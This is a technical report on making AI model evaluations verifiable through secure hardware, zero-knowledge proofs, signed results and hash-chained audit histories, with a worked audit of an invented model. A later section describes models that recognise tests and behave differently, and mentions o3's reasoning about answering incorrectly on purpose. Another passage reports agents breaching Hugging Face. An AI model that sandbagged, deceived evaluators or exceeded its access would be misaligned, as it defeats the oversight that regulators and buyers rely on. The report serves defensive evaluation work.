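| Tokens per second | 1.84 | 2.04 | 202 |
| Price per 100,000 tokens | $5.80 | $2.61 | $0.12 |
| MMLU accuracy | 51.4% | 52.6% | 58.9% |

The paper gives the cost of enclave inference as 21.7 times that of GPU inference, but the prices in its table put it at about 48 times. The lower figure matches the CPU run without an enclave, which cost $2.61, about 21.7 times the GPU's $0.12.

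Most of the slowdown came from using a CPU. The enclave itself reduced speed by only about 10%, though it more than doubled the price because it needed a larger machine. The enclave probably didn't cause the lower accuracy, because the 4-bit model did about as badly outside it. The paper attributes the accuracy gap to reduced precision and a difference in context size.

### What secure hardware costs now

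Newer GPUs have a confidential mode, so evaluators no longer have to use CPUs. *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (Asad and Grunseid, 2026) compares the speed of the same models with this mode on and off, on one machine with eight Nvidia B200 GPUs. With the right settings, confidential mode made a model with 229 billion parameters about 1.5% slower on four GPUs and about 3% slower on eight. With standard software settings, the slowdown could reach 30 to 40%.

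The difference comes from how the CPU and GPU communicate. The GPU calculates at its normal speed, but each command from the CPU crosses an encrypted channel and takes about 12 microseconds longer. In a simulation, one step of text generation needed about 181 commands. Confidential mode made the step take 2.41 times as long when the CPU sent the commands one at a time, but 1.04 times as long when it sent them as a single package.

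The 1 to 3% figure may be too low for some evaluations. Asad and Grunseid also found high penalties for work with long prompts and short answers, which describes many multiple-choice tests. On the older H200 GPU, *EnclaveX* (2026) found high overhead for small batches and short inputs, which fell as batches and inputs grew. *The Serialized Bridge* (2026) reports that moving data between CPU and GPU has a larger relative overhead on the Blackwell generation, which includes the B200. An evaluator can reduce the penalty by sending many questions at once.

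Asad and Grunseid work at Confidential.ai, which appears to have a commercial interest in low overhead figures. They didn't measure the time needed to start the TEE or produce the attestation, but that omission matters little for a test that runs for hours. Even a 40% overhead would be far smaller than the earlier prototype's 48-fold overhead.

### Signed accuracy statements

The signing itself was already cheap in 2024. Duddu, Järvinen and colleagues (2024), in *LAMINATOR*, built a system that produces signed statements about a model's accuracy, fairness and training. For accuracy, a program inside Intel's SGX, an early type of TEE, loads the model and the test set, hashes both and calculates the score. The chip then signs

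(digest of the model, digest of the test set, accuracy).

Hashing and signing added at most 0.35% to the running time of an accuracy test. Both runs in that comparison used SGX, so the figure excludes the overhead of SGX itself. The largest model had 14.7 million parameters, and Llama-3.1-8B has about 540 times as many.

Signing every answer separately added much more overhead for such small models, between 39% and 3,955%. An evaluation needs only one signature at the end, so this matters mainly for services that want to attest to each response.

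The hospital could easily miss that a chip will sign the output of any program, including one that ignores the model and always prints "20 harmful answers". The attestation for that program would be genuine. Duddu and colleagues' verifier therefore keeps a list of approved programs, identified by digest, with the claims that each one may make. Somebody competent has to read a program's code before adding it to the list. If the evaluator keeps its test code secret, the hospital has to trust whoever was allowed to see it, such as the regulator in *Attestable Audits*.

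### Zero-knowledge proofs

A zero-knowledge proof lets a verifier check that a statement is true without learning the secret behind it. Here, the secret is the model's weights, and the statement is that a model with a particular digest gives a particular answer to a particular prompt. The hospital can check the proof mathematically, without having to trust a chip maker.

*Verifiable evaluations of machine learning models using zkSNARKs* (South, Camuto and colleagues, 2024) applies this to whole evaluations. The software turns the model into a circuit, a fixed list of arithmetic steps, and generates a large proving key for the developer and a small verification key for everyone else. The developer runs the test in the usual way and produces a proof for each answer. The developer can then publish all the proofs, which lets anyone calculate the score but reveals the answers, or combine them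 into one proof that reveals only the score.

The hospital could later challenge the developer to prove that the same weights produced a particular answer from the live service. South and colleagues call their approach "predict, then prove" because the developer can send the answer immediately and the proof later. If the hospital challenges answers at random, a developer that often substitutes another model is likely to fail a challenge eventually.

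Generating the proofs took far too much time and memory for large models. One proof for a nanoGPT language model with 250,000 parameters took 2,781 seconds and needed a 219-gigabyte proving key. Each generated token needs its own proof, so at that rate a test with 1,000 one-token answers would take one machine about 32 days, although several machines could share the work. Checking a proof took only 2.69 seconds. *NanoZK* (2026) reports that EZKL, the toolkit South and colleagues used, could handle a model block with an internal width of 512 on a 64-gigabyte machine, but ran out of memory beyond that. Llama-3.1-8B has a width of 4,096.

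Later systems are thousands of times more efficient for their size. *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (2026) measured zkLLM, a system from 2024, at 388.3 seconds for one inference by Llama-2-7B, a model 28,000 times larger than that nanoGPT. *Sable* (2026) compares several systems by dividing proving time by the number of parameters and tokens:

| System | Picoseconds per parameter and token | Hides the weights? |
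|---|---|---|
| zkLLM | 30.2 | Yes |
| FlashProve | 0.56 | Yes |
| Sable | 0.48 to 0.75 | No |

The FlashProve figure counts only the parameters that the model uses for each token, and the systems ran on different hardware. Still, the table gives a rough idea of how long it would take to prove an evaluation. For a test of a 32-billion-parameter model involving 500,000 tokens, the proofs would take about five and a half days at zkLLM's rate and between two and three and a half hours at Sable's. These are extrapolations, and long prompts could increase the times considerably.

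Even the fast systems usually prove something slightly different from what the developer runs. They convert the model to whole-number arithmetic, while real services use floating-point numbers, which round differently. Song notes that when two next words are almost equally likely, a small rounding difference can change the answer. An honest developer might then be unable to prove its own result. According to Song, proving with FlashProve also takes about 71 to 93 times as long as an ordinary system takes to read the prompt.

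*FlashProve-Next* tries to avoid this by checking random samples of the original floating-point computation, with a small allowance for rounding. Under its default settings, however, a provider could replace just under half the tokens in every response and still pass. Song designed the system to catch providers that secretly use a cheaper model to save money, and explicitly excludes small changes to the output from its guarantees.

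That gap would be serious in a safety test. A developer could replace the first few words of a harmful answer with an apology, and the genuine model would probably continue with a refusal. Lowering the limit from 50% to 10% makes the proof take about 6.6 times as much computation and might still allow this substitution. The system is also new, and its author is a single independent researcher.

*Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* describes a faster method that commits to the whole computation and opens only samples of it. The commitment takes 5.8 milliseconds and verification takes about 12 milliseconds. Checking only samples can miss a small change elsewhere in the computation. The samples also reveal some of the model's weights, so a developer with valuable weights might reasonably prefer a TEE.

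### Hiding the model's name from the judges

A TEE or a proof can show which program graded the answers, but that program may still be biased. Many evaluations use language models as judges, and these may score an answer differently if the input identifies the company whose model wrote it. An evaluator can hide the names, but outsiders have to trust that it did.

*Who Verifies the Benchmark?* (Pardasani and Singh, 2026) proposes a commit-and-reveal protocol. The judge receives another model's answer without that model's name, chooses a score and puts a salted commitment to it on a blockchain, a shared public ledger. The other model reveals its name only after this. The judge then opens the commitment and a program on the blockchain checks it, so the judge can't change the score after learning the name.

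The pilot study tested whether judges are biased but didn't test whether the protocol prevents bias. Seven models judged three models' answers to 58 questions, once without the answering models' names and once with them. On political questions, Llama 3.3 70B scored OpenAI's GPT OSS 120B higher by 1.56 points when it knew the name (p = 0.0033). On questions about the "chip war", GLM 5.1 scored Sarvam M, an Indian model, higher by 7 points when it knew the name (p = 0.0249). Most differences on factual questions were small.

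These results are weaker than they look. The published results for factual questions cover 18 pairs of judge and author, so about one pair should fall below p = 0.05 by chance, and one does. Two of the 18 pairs for subjective questions do. A standard correction for 18 comparisons would require p to be below about 0.0028, and the lowest value in either set is 0.0042. The paper doesn't report such a correction and calls for larger samples. It also defines the gap as the anonymous score minus the named score, which would reverse the direction of every effect described in its text.

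The protocol could be useful even if the bias turns out to be small, because it adds little overhead and produces a record that outsiders can check. The record proves only that the judge fixed its score before the official reveal of the model's name. The evaluator could have told the judge the name privately, and Pardasani and Singh acknowledge that a judge might recognise a model by its writing style. They suggest adding a trusted execution environment (TEE), which could show exactly what the judge received.

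### Broken hardware

A hardware attestation is reliable only if the chip's key stays secret. Duddu and colleagues acknowledge that anyone who obtains that key can defeat their system, and cite Foreshadow, a 2018 attack that extracted keys from Intel SGX. With such a key, a dishonest evaluator could sign an attestation for a test that never ran. *Attestable Audits* cites later attacks on other TEEs, including one from 2025 that used memory aliasing, in which two addresses refer to the same memory.

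The attestation includes digests of the chip's firmware, so the hospital can reject results from versions with known flaws. This check doesn't protect against flaws that only the attacker knows about. Running the test in a data centre that neither the developer nor the evaluator controls would also be safer, since some attacks need physical access.

Another defence is to repeat the test on TEEs from several makers and require the results to agree. The hospital can then trust the score more, because a forger would have to break every type of chip. But the developer has to load its weights into each TEE, and *Attestable Audits* notes that a single broken TEE could leak them. Using three makers therefore roughly triples the developer's risk.

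An attacker can also change the software on a secure chip after it starts. *A Framework for Continuous Remote Attestation in Confidential Computing Environments* (Spina, Warner and colleagues, 2026), a draft from the US research organisation MITRE and two companies, warns that most attestations describe the software only as it was at startup. A program that passes this check could load unauthorised code an hour later. The draft proposes checking the running system at regular intervals. For an evaluation, the easiest precaution is to start a new TEE for each test and shut it down afterwards, which gives an attacker less time to change the software.

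### Accurate results from misleading tests

Every method so far tries to show that the evaluator ran the test as described, but the test itself may be flawed. South and colleagues write of their own proofs that an attestation is "only as useful as the evaluation itself." Kirgis and colleagues found that errors and ambiguities in τ-Bench Airline, a customer-service test for agents, caused a nearly 50% underestimate of leading agents' ability to succeed five times in a row. They also cite a finding that project maintainers would reject half of the solutions that pass SWE-Bench, a programming test. A TEE would have produced valid signatures for all of these scores.

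Contaminated training data causes a similar problem. If version 3 was trained on the test questions and answers, it can score well from memory, and a zero-knowledge proof will confirm that it gave those answers. Running the test in a TEE helps keep the questions out of future training data, but it can't help if the model has already been trained on them.

LAMINATOR suggests a partial solution, because it can also attest that a model was trained on a particular dataset. A program in the TEE could search that dataset for the test questions without showing the data to anyone. It would find exact copies easily but might miss a translation or a paraphrase. Nobody has shown that training attestation works for a leading model, so evaluators will probably do better to write new questions after the developer has fixed the weights.

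The hardest case is a model that behaves differently when it recognises a test. Version 3 might refuse every harmful request that looks like a benchmark question and comply when the same request comes from a customer. The weights are identical in both cases, so their digest matches and any proof about them is valid. Repeating the test doesn't help, because the model will recognise it again.

Transcripts sometimes reveal a model's intent to deceive, as when o3's reasoning mentioned answering questions incorrectly on purpose. Kirgis and colleagues note that a model that considers deceiving its evaluators and then answers honestly gets the same score as one that never considers it, so only the transcript shows the difference. But a model may omit its reasons from its written reasoning, or the developer may not release that reasoning.

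The evaluator can make its prompts look more like real requests or, with customers' permission, test the model on a sample of real ones. If the service attests to each answer, customers can contribute evidence too. A hospital that received a harmful answer from version 3 could give a regulator the signed prompt and response, along with the audit result for the same weights. The developer couldn't then claim that a different model had produced the answer.

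## Auditing a model's full history

Before opening any files, an auditor has to decide which claims to check. *Auditable Claims about AI Agents* requires each claim to specify the policy and its version, the actions and period covered, the records that would settle it and who writes them, and the rule for deciding it. "Version 3 refused at least 90% of the prompts in version 1.0 of the refusal test, according to a result signed before its release" comes much closer to this standard than "Our model is safe", because the auditor and the developer can agree in advance which records would settle it.

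### The verification algorithm

The procedure below combines the checks from earlier sections. It assumes the model has a single chain, in which each evaluator signs its own records. H is the hash function, and `note` adds a problem to the auditor's list.

```
FROM OUTSIDE THE DEVELOPER
  anchors    first public key of each evaluator
  head       digest and number of the latest record, with witnesses'
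             countersignatures
  releases   name, date and model digest of every released version
  revoked    untrustworthy keys, and the time from which each is revoked
  claims     claims to check, with a rule for deciding each one

FROM THE DEVELOPER OR LOG OPERATOR
  records    with signatures, timestamps and inclusion proofs

 1  check that enough witnesses signed head, and recently enough
 2  if any record is unreadable: note FORMAT, ask for a better copy
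 3  key = anchors;  number = 0;  expected = 000...0
 4  for each record r, in order:
 5      if r.sequence is not number + 1:          note SEQUENCE
 6      if r.previous is not expected:            note LINK
 7      if key[r.signer] did not sign r:          note SIGNATURE
 8      if that key is in revoked, and no
        timestamp puts r before the revocation:   note REVOKED
 9      if r is a key rotation:
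            if both the old and new keys signed r:
                key[r.signer] = r.new_key
            otherwise:                            note SIGNATURE
10      if no timestamp covers r and signature:   note TIME
11      if r has no valid inclusion proof:        note LOG
12      number = r.sequence;  expected = H(r)
13  if number or expected differs from head:      note HEAD
14  for each result: find the release with the
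    same model digest, or                         note MODEL
15  for each release: list its results, or        note UNTESTED
16  for each correction: if the original
    evaluator signed it, mark the old record as
    superseded; otherwise                         note CORRECTION
17  for each registration past its deadline: find
    a result or cancellation, or                  note OPEN
18  for each claim: report verified, contradicted
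    or cannot be determined
```

The first group of inputs must come from a source other than the developer. Otherwise, the developer could cut records from the end of the chain and supply a head to match, or leave a version it never tested off the list of releases. The auditor can compile that list from announcements, change logs and download sites. For a closed model, though, the digests usually come from the developer, so a match at line 14 is weaker evidence. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* describes one remedy, a signed version history that tracks a model from development to deployment and shows that the deployed model is the one evaluated.

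Lines 5 to 7 check each record's number, link and signature. *aiAuthZ* (2026), a system that logs what AI agents are allowed to do, has a similar checker that reports the first break and whether the number, the link or the record's own digest is wrong. An audit should continue past the first break. An edit to record 41 breaks the link in record 42 but not the one in record 43, so the auditor can locate the damage and check the remaining records.

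Some later checks may become impossible, however. If a key rotation fails at line 9, the auditor doesn't know which key to use for that evaluator's later records. Abak distinguishes a failed check from one that couldn't be run, and never counts the latter as a pass. An outside programmer built a verifier for Abak's format and tried it on 18 cases, and its only disagreement with the expected results came from this distinction. The signer's key in that case was revoked, so the verifier never ran the signature check and reported "not evaluated", but the expected result was a pass. The project's records treat the expected result as wrong.

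The auditor should also check that the timestamp token predates any challenge to the result. *Making AI-Assisted Grant Evaluation Auditable without Exposing the Model* (2026) calls for such a timestamp from a trusted authority. A token that the evaluator obtained the day after a complaint would prove very little.

The auditor checks for corrections after matching the digests. If a correction changes the model digest, the auditor has to repeat lines 14 and 15 with the new one. Other corrections change only how readers should interpret a result. Ku and Siddiqui (2026), in *Verification-Time Dependency on a Disappearing Evaluator*, describe one in Siddiqui's earlier data. The original publication presented pairs of models as predecessor and successor when they were different members of the same family. The new version corrects the label and leaves the measurements and data files unchanged, so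 an auditor who looked only for changed numbers would miss the correction.

Existing software covers part of the procedure. insidellms can sign and verify the files from a single run. Its guide recommends comparing a new run with an earlier one and blocking the release if anything has changed. An auditor would still need software for the chain, the keys, the releases and the registrations.

### What each failure can mean

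Kao's published algorithm for checking one record returns only "accept" or "reject". An auditor also needs the reason for a rejection, because every failure has at least one innocent explanation.

| Problem | Possible deception | Possible innocent cause |
|---|---|---|
| FORMAT | A repeated field shows different results to different readers | The evaluator adopted a newer format |
| SEQUENCE | Somebody removed a record | An export failed partway |
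| LINK | Somebody edited the previous record | A database rearranged its JSON |
| SIGNATURE | Somebody forged or edited the record | The auditor started with the wrong key |
| REVOKED | A thief signed the record | The evaluator signed it before the theft but didn't get a timestamp |
| TIME | The evaluator backdated the record | The timestamping service was offline |
| LOG | The log operator hid an entry | The log is slow or damaged |
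| HEAD | Somebody cut off or rewrote the chain | The auditor's copy is a few days old |
| MODEL | The evaluator tested a different model | The developer saved the same weights in another file format |
| UNTESTED | The developer hid a failure | The results are in another chain |
| CORRECTION | The developer tried to change a failed test into a pass | The evaluator closed and a successor signed |
| OPEN | The evaluator hid a failure | Somebody forgot to cancel the test |

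A digest mismatch can affect thousands of people even when nobody has tampered with the files. GitHub's *Update on the future stability of source code archives and hashes* (2023) describes how this happened on 30 January 2023, when GitHub updated the software that compresses source code for download. The files inside each archive were identical, but the compressed bytes were slightly different, so the digests changed. Many systems compared new downloads with previously saved digests and stopped when they didn't match. GitHub reversed the change and promised to keep the archives byte-for-byte stable for at least a year.

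An auditor who finds a MODEL problem should therefore ask for both sets of files and compare the weights in them. If the weights are identical and only the file format differs, the developer can record the conversion and the old result can stand. If the conversion also quantized the weights, the model needs another test.

Logs can also fail. In June 2021, Google's monitoring found a single wrong bit in one digest in Yeti2022, a certificate log that DigiCert operated. O'Brien (2021), in *Retiring DigiCert Yeti2022 Log in Chrome*, explains that the log could not recover because the operator would have needed to find data that hashed to the damaged digest. The most likely cause was a hardware error, but anyone who rebuilt the tree from the log's entries would have got a head that did not match the log's, just as if the operator had altered an entry. Ibarra Lopez (2025), in *Retiring Digicert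 Yeti 2025 log in Chrome*, reports unrecoverable errors in a second DigiCert log four years later. An evaluator that registers each record in two logs can still prove inclusion if one of them fails.

### A history of nine records

Suppose the hospital is considering Medley, an invented model with three releases. Medley 1 came out on 2 February 2026, Medley 2 on 4 May and Medley 3 on 7 September. Example Evaluations Ltd and a second invented company, Specimen Labs, sign records in the same chain.

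| Record | Date | Signer and key | Contents |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 12 January | Example, key A1 | Registers R-1: refusal test of Medley 1, 500 prompts, pass mark 90% |
| 2 | 26 January | Example, key A1 | Result of R-1: 485 refusals (97%) |
| 3 | 9 March | Example, key A1 | Correction to record 2: 480 refusals (96%) |
| 4 | 1 April | Example, keys A1 and A2 | Replaces key A1 with key A2 |
| 5 | 7 April | Example, key A2 | Registers R-2: refusal test of Medley 2, due 30 April |
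| 6 | 3 August | Specimen, key B1 | Registers R-3: refusal test of Medley 3, 500 prompts, pass mark 90% |
| 7 | 17 August | Specimen, key B1 | Result of R-3: 465 refusals (93%) |
| 8 | 18 August | Example, key A2 | Registers R-4: medical advice test of Medley 3, pass mark 80% |
| 9 | 28 August | Example, key A2 | Result of R-4: 84% |

The auditor starts with keys A1 and B1, which the evaluators supplied directly. Records 1 to 3 verify with A1. Record 4 is signed with both A1 and A2, so from record 5 onwards the auditor uses A2 for Example Evaluations. The rotation doesn't affect Specimen Labs, whose records still verify with B1. Every record has a timestamp and an inclusion proof, and the digest of record 9 matches the head from the witnesses, so no record is missing from the end.

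The auditor then compares the model digests with those of the releases. The digests in records 2 and 3 match Medley 1, and the digest in record 7 matches Medley 3. The digest in record 9 doesn't match any release, though the record's name field contains "Medley 3". No result has Medley 2's digest. Example Evaluations signed the correction in record 3, so the auditor accepts it and marks record 2 as superseded. Five months after its deadline, R-2 has neither a result nor a cancellation.

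### The audit report

```
AUDIT OF MEDLEY 1, 2 AND 3                          5 October 2026

Head      Record 9, digest 7be2..., with countersignatures from
          10 of 15 witnesses on 4 October
Keys      The evaluators supplied their first keys directly
Times     Tokens from an outside timestamping authority
Rules     Hospital, developer and auditor agreed them on
          21 September, before the auditor read the records
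Skipped   No checks

RECORDS
All nine records are present up to the head, in order, with valid
signatures and timestamps.

CLAIMS
1  Specimen Labs reported a 93% refusal rate for Medley 3.
   VERIFIED. Record 7. The model digest matches the release.

2  Medley 1 refused 97% of the test prompts.
   CONTRADICTED. Record 3 corrects the figure to 96%.

3  Every release had a result in this history before launch.
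   CONTRADICTED. Medley 2 had none.

Claim 4, that no version has ever failed the refusal test, cannot be determined because the outcome of R-2 is missing and there is no evidence to rule out unrecorded tests.

5  Medley 3 passed the medical advice test.
   CANNOT BE DETERMINED. Record 9 shows a pass, but for files that
   match no release. The files from that test are missing.

We cannot determine whether claim 6, that Medley 3's refusal rate is no more than 2 points below Medley 1's, is true. The measured fall is 3 points, with a 95% interval of 0.2 to 5.8, so we would need larger samples.

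RECORD-KEEPING
R-2 passed its deadline without a result or a cancellation.

OUTSIDE THIS AUDIT
Whether the evaluators ran the tests as described, and whether the
tests predict how Medley would behave in a hospital.

Signature of the auditor
```

The layout borrows from reports on electronic signatures, which have long had formal rules. ETSI's *Draft EN 319 102-1 V1.2.3* (2021), from a European standards body, requires a validation report to state the result, the rules applied, the time for which the result holds and the procedure used. The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2025/1942* (2025) also requires certain approved signature-checking services to sign their reports, state where each proof of a date came from, and list any rules they ignored. These requirements don't apply to AI evaluations, but an audit report without those details would be hard for anyone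 else to check.

The two findings of "contradicted" don't mean that anyone lied. The 97% figure was the latest available until 9 March, and the developer may have forgotten to update its website. The auditor can tell that claim 3 is false because it concerns the contents of the history, which the auditor has in full, but can't tell from the history whether anyone tested Medley 2.

The report lists the unclosed registration separately, even though it also affects claim 4. *Auditable Claims about AI Agents* recommends this for lost logs, so that nobody is accused of a violation just because a record is missing. In its worked example, a company loses an hour of approval logs while moving its storage. The auditor can't find the required approval for an email from that hour in any surviving record. Somebody may have given the approval, so the auditor reports being unable to determine whether the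 email was approved, and separately reports that the company lost the log.

### Why one pass or fail is not enough

A single pass-or-fail grade for Medley would mislead the hospital. A pass would hide the release of Medley 2 without a recorded test, and from a fail the hospital couldn't tell whether the auditor had found an honest correction or a forged signature.

A single grade would also reward poor record-keeping. If an open registration or a correction could make the whole history fail, a developer would be safest registering nothing and asking its evaluators to correct nothing, since a short chain with neither would pass.

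An audit should also distinguish missing evidence from contrary evidence. ETSI classifies the result of a signature check as passed, failed or indeterminate. If the signing key has been revoked, the signature fails only if there is proof that it was made after the revocation. Without evidence of the date, the result is indeterminate, and the report has to explain what is missing. The auditor can then look for an old timestamp and try again. New certificates or revocation lists can settle an indeterminate result, but they shouldn't reverse a pass or a fail. New proof of when the signature existed sometimes can, which is another reason to date the report.

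The hospital can still make a yes-or-no decision about buying Medley by setting its own rule, such as buying only if claims 1 and 5 are verified. Under that rule, "cannot be determined" has the same effect as a failure, so the developer can't benefit from losing a file. EU law does something similar. If a signature fails any of the extra checks for "qualified" status, the report lists it as indeterminate, and it does not count as qualified. A "cannot be determined" result differs from a failure in that the developer knows what to give the auditor. For claim 5, that could be the files that Example Evaluations tested.

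As a compromise, Abak prints a one-word summary alongside all the individual checks. The summary is "failure" if any check failed, "incomplete" if none failed but some evidence is missing or unclear, and "satisfied" otherwise. Medley's six claims would get "failure" because of the outdated percentage and the missing test. A reader who saw only that word would learn little, so the individual findings should come first.

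### Comparing scores across versions

Claim 6 compares a test of Medley 1 with a test of Medley 3. The comparison makes sense only if both evaluators used the same test, scoring rule and settings. The auditor can check most of this by comparing the digests of the test code and settings in the two records. The digests of the prompts differ because each evaluator drew its own 500 at random from the same pool. This is acceptable if the records identify the pool and the sampling method.

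Ku and Siddiqui show how easily settings can differ. They compared how Llama 3.3 70B and the replacement the hosting company recommended, GPT-OSS 120B, answered the same 50 approve-or-decline cases. The models' usual decisions differed in 19 cases, or 38%. But Llama had a limit of 120 tokens per answer, while GPT-OSS had a limit of 900 and an instruction to use little reasoning. Ku and Siddiqui disclose this and don't treat the comparison as a controlled experiment. An auditor who saw only the two approval rates, 46% and 12%, might have blamed the models for the entire difference.

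Even with identical settings, two samples of prompts will usually give slightly different scores. For independent samples, Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, combines the uncertainty of the two scores into a standard error for the difference:

SE = √(p₁(1 − p₁)/n₁ + p₂(1 − p₂)/n₂).

For a fall from 96% to 93% on 500 prompts each, this gives

SE = √(0.96 × 0.04/500 + 0.93 × 0.07/500) ≈ 0.0144, or 1.44 points.

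A 95% interval extends 1.96 standard errors on either side of the 3-point difference, from about 0.2 to 5.8 points. The refusal rate therefore seems to have fallen, but the fall could be anywhere from almost nothing to nearly 6 points. The agreed limit of 2 points is inside the interval, so the auditor can neither verify nor contradict claim 6. If the measured rates stayed the same, each evaluator would need about 4,000 prompts for the whole interval to be above 2 points.

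Using the same prompts for both versions can narrow the interval. Suppose both evaluators had used the same 500 prompts, and Medley 3 had answered 17 harmful requests that Medley 1 refused, while refusing 2 that Medley 1 answered. The difference is still 15 prompts, or 3 points, but the interval is now 1.3 to 4.7 points. Comparing the versions prompt by prompt reduces the noise caused by some prompts being harder than others. Miller recommends this method wherever it is feasible. The auditor needs the result for each prompt, which is another reason for evaluators to keep their transcripts.

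The formula underestimates the error if the prompts are related. For example, 500 prompts might be 100 requests in five wordings each, and a model that refuses one wording will probably refuse the others. Miller found that, on real tests with such groups, the correct standard error was 1.1 times the simple one for RACE-H, a reading test, 1.88 times for a set of translated mathematics questions, and 3.05 times for DROP, another reading test. If the correct error for Medley were also 1.88 times the simple one, the interval would run from a rise of 2.3 points to a fall of 8.3, and the auditor couldn't conclude that the refusal rate had fallen. Standard errors may often be underestimated. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites a finding that typical evaluation software reports standard errors 40 to 60% too small.

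The change of evaluator may also have affected the score. Specimen Labs tested Medley 3 and Example Evaluations tested Medley 1, so any difference in their methods could look like a difference between the versions. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* checks for this kind of problem with a null test, which applies the comparison method to two samples from the same model and should find no difference. Specimen Labs could run a similar check by testing Medley 1 and comparing its result with the 96%.

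That requires access to Medley 1, which may no longer be available. Ku and Siddiqui report a median of about 16 months between release and retirement for 22 models from three providers. Any model that graded the answers must also still be available, since a new grading model may score the same answer differently. An evaluator that expects to make comparisons over several years should therefore test each new version alongside the old one while both are available.

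### False alarms

A comparison with a 95% interval has about a 5% chance of showing a difference when there is none. This becomes a problem when a history contains many tests. Suppose a developer runs 40 independent tests on each new version and the latest version is no better or worse than the last. On average, two tests will still show a "significant" change, and the chance of at least one is

1 − 0.95^40 ≈ 87%.

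An auditor who searches the history and reports only the largest drop will nearly always have something to report, and the developer can do the same with improvements.

*evalci* (Chandrahas, 2026) applies a standard correction for multiple comparisons to a published ranking of nine language models on MMLU, a broad knowledge test. Three of the eight gaps between neighbouring models would each pass the usual 5% significance threshold on their own, but not after correction for all 36 pairs of models. The analysis had only overall scores, but Chandrahas notes that comparing the models question by question could have reduced the number of non-significant gaps, not increased it. The correction doesn't account for differences in how developers obtained their scores, and the published table doesn't make clear whether there were any.

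The correction, Holm's method, ranks the comparisons by p-value, the probability of a difference at least that large if nothing had changed. With 40 comparisons, the smallest p-value has to be below 0.05/40, or 0.00125, the next below 0.05/39, and so on until one fails. Medley's fall from 96% to 93% has a p-value of about 0.037, so it would not count as significant as one of 40 comparisons. The less strict Benjamini-Hochberg method limits the expected proportion of false alarms among the differences it flags.

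With stricter thresholds, the auditor misses more real declines, and in a safety test a missed decline may be worse than a false alarm. The auditor can reduce this problem by choosing a few important comparisons before reading the history, as with claim 6, and applying the correction only to the rest. The evaluator can also repeat a suspicious test with new prompts. If nothing has changed, the second test has about a 2.5% chance of showing another significant fall.

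A non-significant difference also doesn't show that two versions are equally safe, since a very small test will rarely detect a difference even when one exists. To support a claim of "no change", the auditor needs a margin fixed in advance and an interval for the difference that lies entirely inside it.

### What the auditor must judge without cryptography

Even after running every check, the auditor has to decide several things that no digest or signature can settle.

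- **Whether the release list is complete.** The developer may have changed Medley 2's system prompt or safety filter in June without announcing a new version.
- **Why R-2 is still open.** Example Evaluations may have run out of time or money, or Medley 2 may have failed. The auditor can ask both companies for emails, invoices and request logs from April.
- **Whether the correction is believable.** Record 3 lowers a score, which is against the developer's interest. A correction that turned a failure into a pass a week before a launch would deserve a much closer look.
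- **Whether the evaluators are independent.** Two signatures add little if one company owns both evaluators, or if the developer chose them because they always report good results.
- **Whether the tests took place as described.** The auditor can read transcripts or arrange a repeat.
- **Whether an average hides something important.** *Auditable Claims about AI Agents* examines a set of rules for spotting AI agents with excessive permissions. The rules score 0.654 overall, on a scale from 0 to 1, but between 0.411 and 0.961 on individual sources of data. Simply flagging every agent scores 0.601 overall. Medley's 93% could similarly combine near-perfect refusals on weapons with poor ones on drug doses.
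- **Whether the pass mark is high enough.** A 90% refusal rate allows 50 harmful answers in 500, and the hospital may consider even one wrong answer about a lethal dose unacceptable.

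## Uses in regulation and third-party assurance

The hospital wanted its audit of Medley so it could decide whether to buy the model. A regulator, a new auditor, an insurer or a foreign government might read the same history for other reasons. An ordinary signed report already lets any of them check who made a claim, so a hash-chained history is worth the extra work only if they can learn more from it.

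### What a developer knew, and when

California sued OpenAI in November 2026. According to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*, the state's attorney general said that the breach of Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents was one of 80 incidents that showed a "loss of control". A case like this can depend on when a developer learned of a problem.

Suppose version 3 fails a new safety test on 3 September and the developer sells it to the hospital on 10 September. If an outside authority timestamped the record on 4 September, a regulator can show that the result existed six days before the sale. The date in the evaluator's signed report would be weak evidence of this by itself. An anchored chain head from that week also prevents anyone from later substituting a milder report undetected.

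The regulator still has to show that the developer had seen the result. If the developer countersigned each record when it arrived and had that signature timestamped too, this would prove that someone with the developer's key had the record by then. The regulator would need emails or witnesses to find out whether the chief executive had read it. A developer can't use the history to prove that it was unaware of a failure, because it may have known about the failure without anyone recording it.

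### When a new auditor takes over

A new auditor often depends on the developer for the previous auditor's reports, and the worst report could be missing even if all the others are genuine. With a hash chain, the new auditor can get the latest head from the previous auditor or a witness and check that the developer has supplied every record up to it. The chain also includes corrections and unfinished tests, so Medley's new auditor would know to ask about R-2.

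When a company changes auditors, the chain doesn't record why the old auditor believed a doubtful correction or why it left. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) calls for standard terms of engagement that stop companies from shopping for favorable auditors. A departing auditor could also sign a final record listing its unfinished work and its reason for leaving, but a non-disclosure agreement might prevent it from giving the real reason.

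### Buyers and insurers

A hospital may want to rely on an AI model evaluation that somebody else paid for. If it has only a signed report from March, it can't tell whether the evaluator corrected a figure in June. It can find any correction, and check which model files the test covered, if it has an up-to-date history of the evaluation record.

An insurer could also look at the history as it stood on an earlier date. If a customer said in March that its model had passed every recorded test, and a patient came to harm in December, the insurer could compare that statement with the records anchored by March.

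The signatures don't show whether the test is a good guide to how the model will perform in a hospital ward. Abraham and Bucknall found that outsiders also can't trace a provider's answers to the model version the provider evaluated. If the evaluator was careless, a valid signature doesn't give the hospital a right to compensation. For that, the hospital may need a contract in which the evaluator agrees that the hospital can rely on the report.

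### Governments that distrust each other

Suppose two governments agree not to release any model that fails a certain test, and each tests its own country's models. A shared log would stop either from rewriting its results later, if each runs a witness and the log needs both countersignatures. But then either government could halt the log by refusing to sign.

The two governments could add a neutral third witness and accept any two of the three signatures. Neither government could then block the log alone, but one dishonest government could help the log operator show different histories to the other two witnesses (a split view). With four witnesses and a threshold of three, a split view would need at least 2 × 3 − 4 = 2 dishonest witnesses, and any one witness could refuse to sign without stopping the log.

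Either government could still enter a false pass in the log. Ansari notes that governments could jointly set up certification authorities and recognise each other's certificates. However, Ansari examined twenty mechanisms for governing AI models in use and rated none adequate against a highly capable state that runs the model itself. The two governments would probably need to run the tests together. The log would then mainly help to settle later arguments about what both sides had seen.

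### What current laws require

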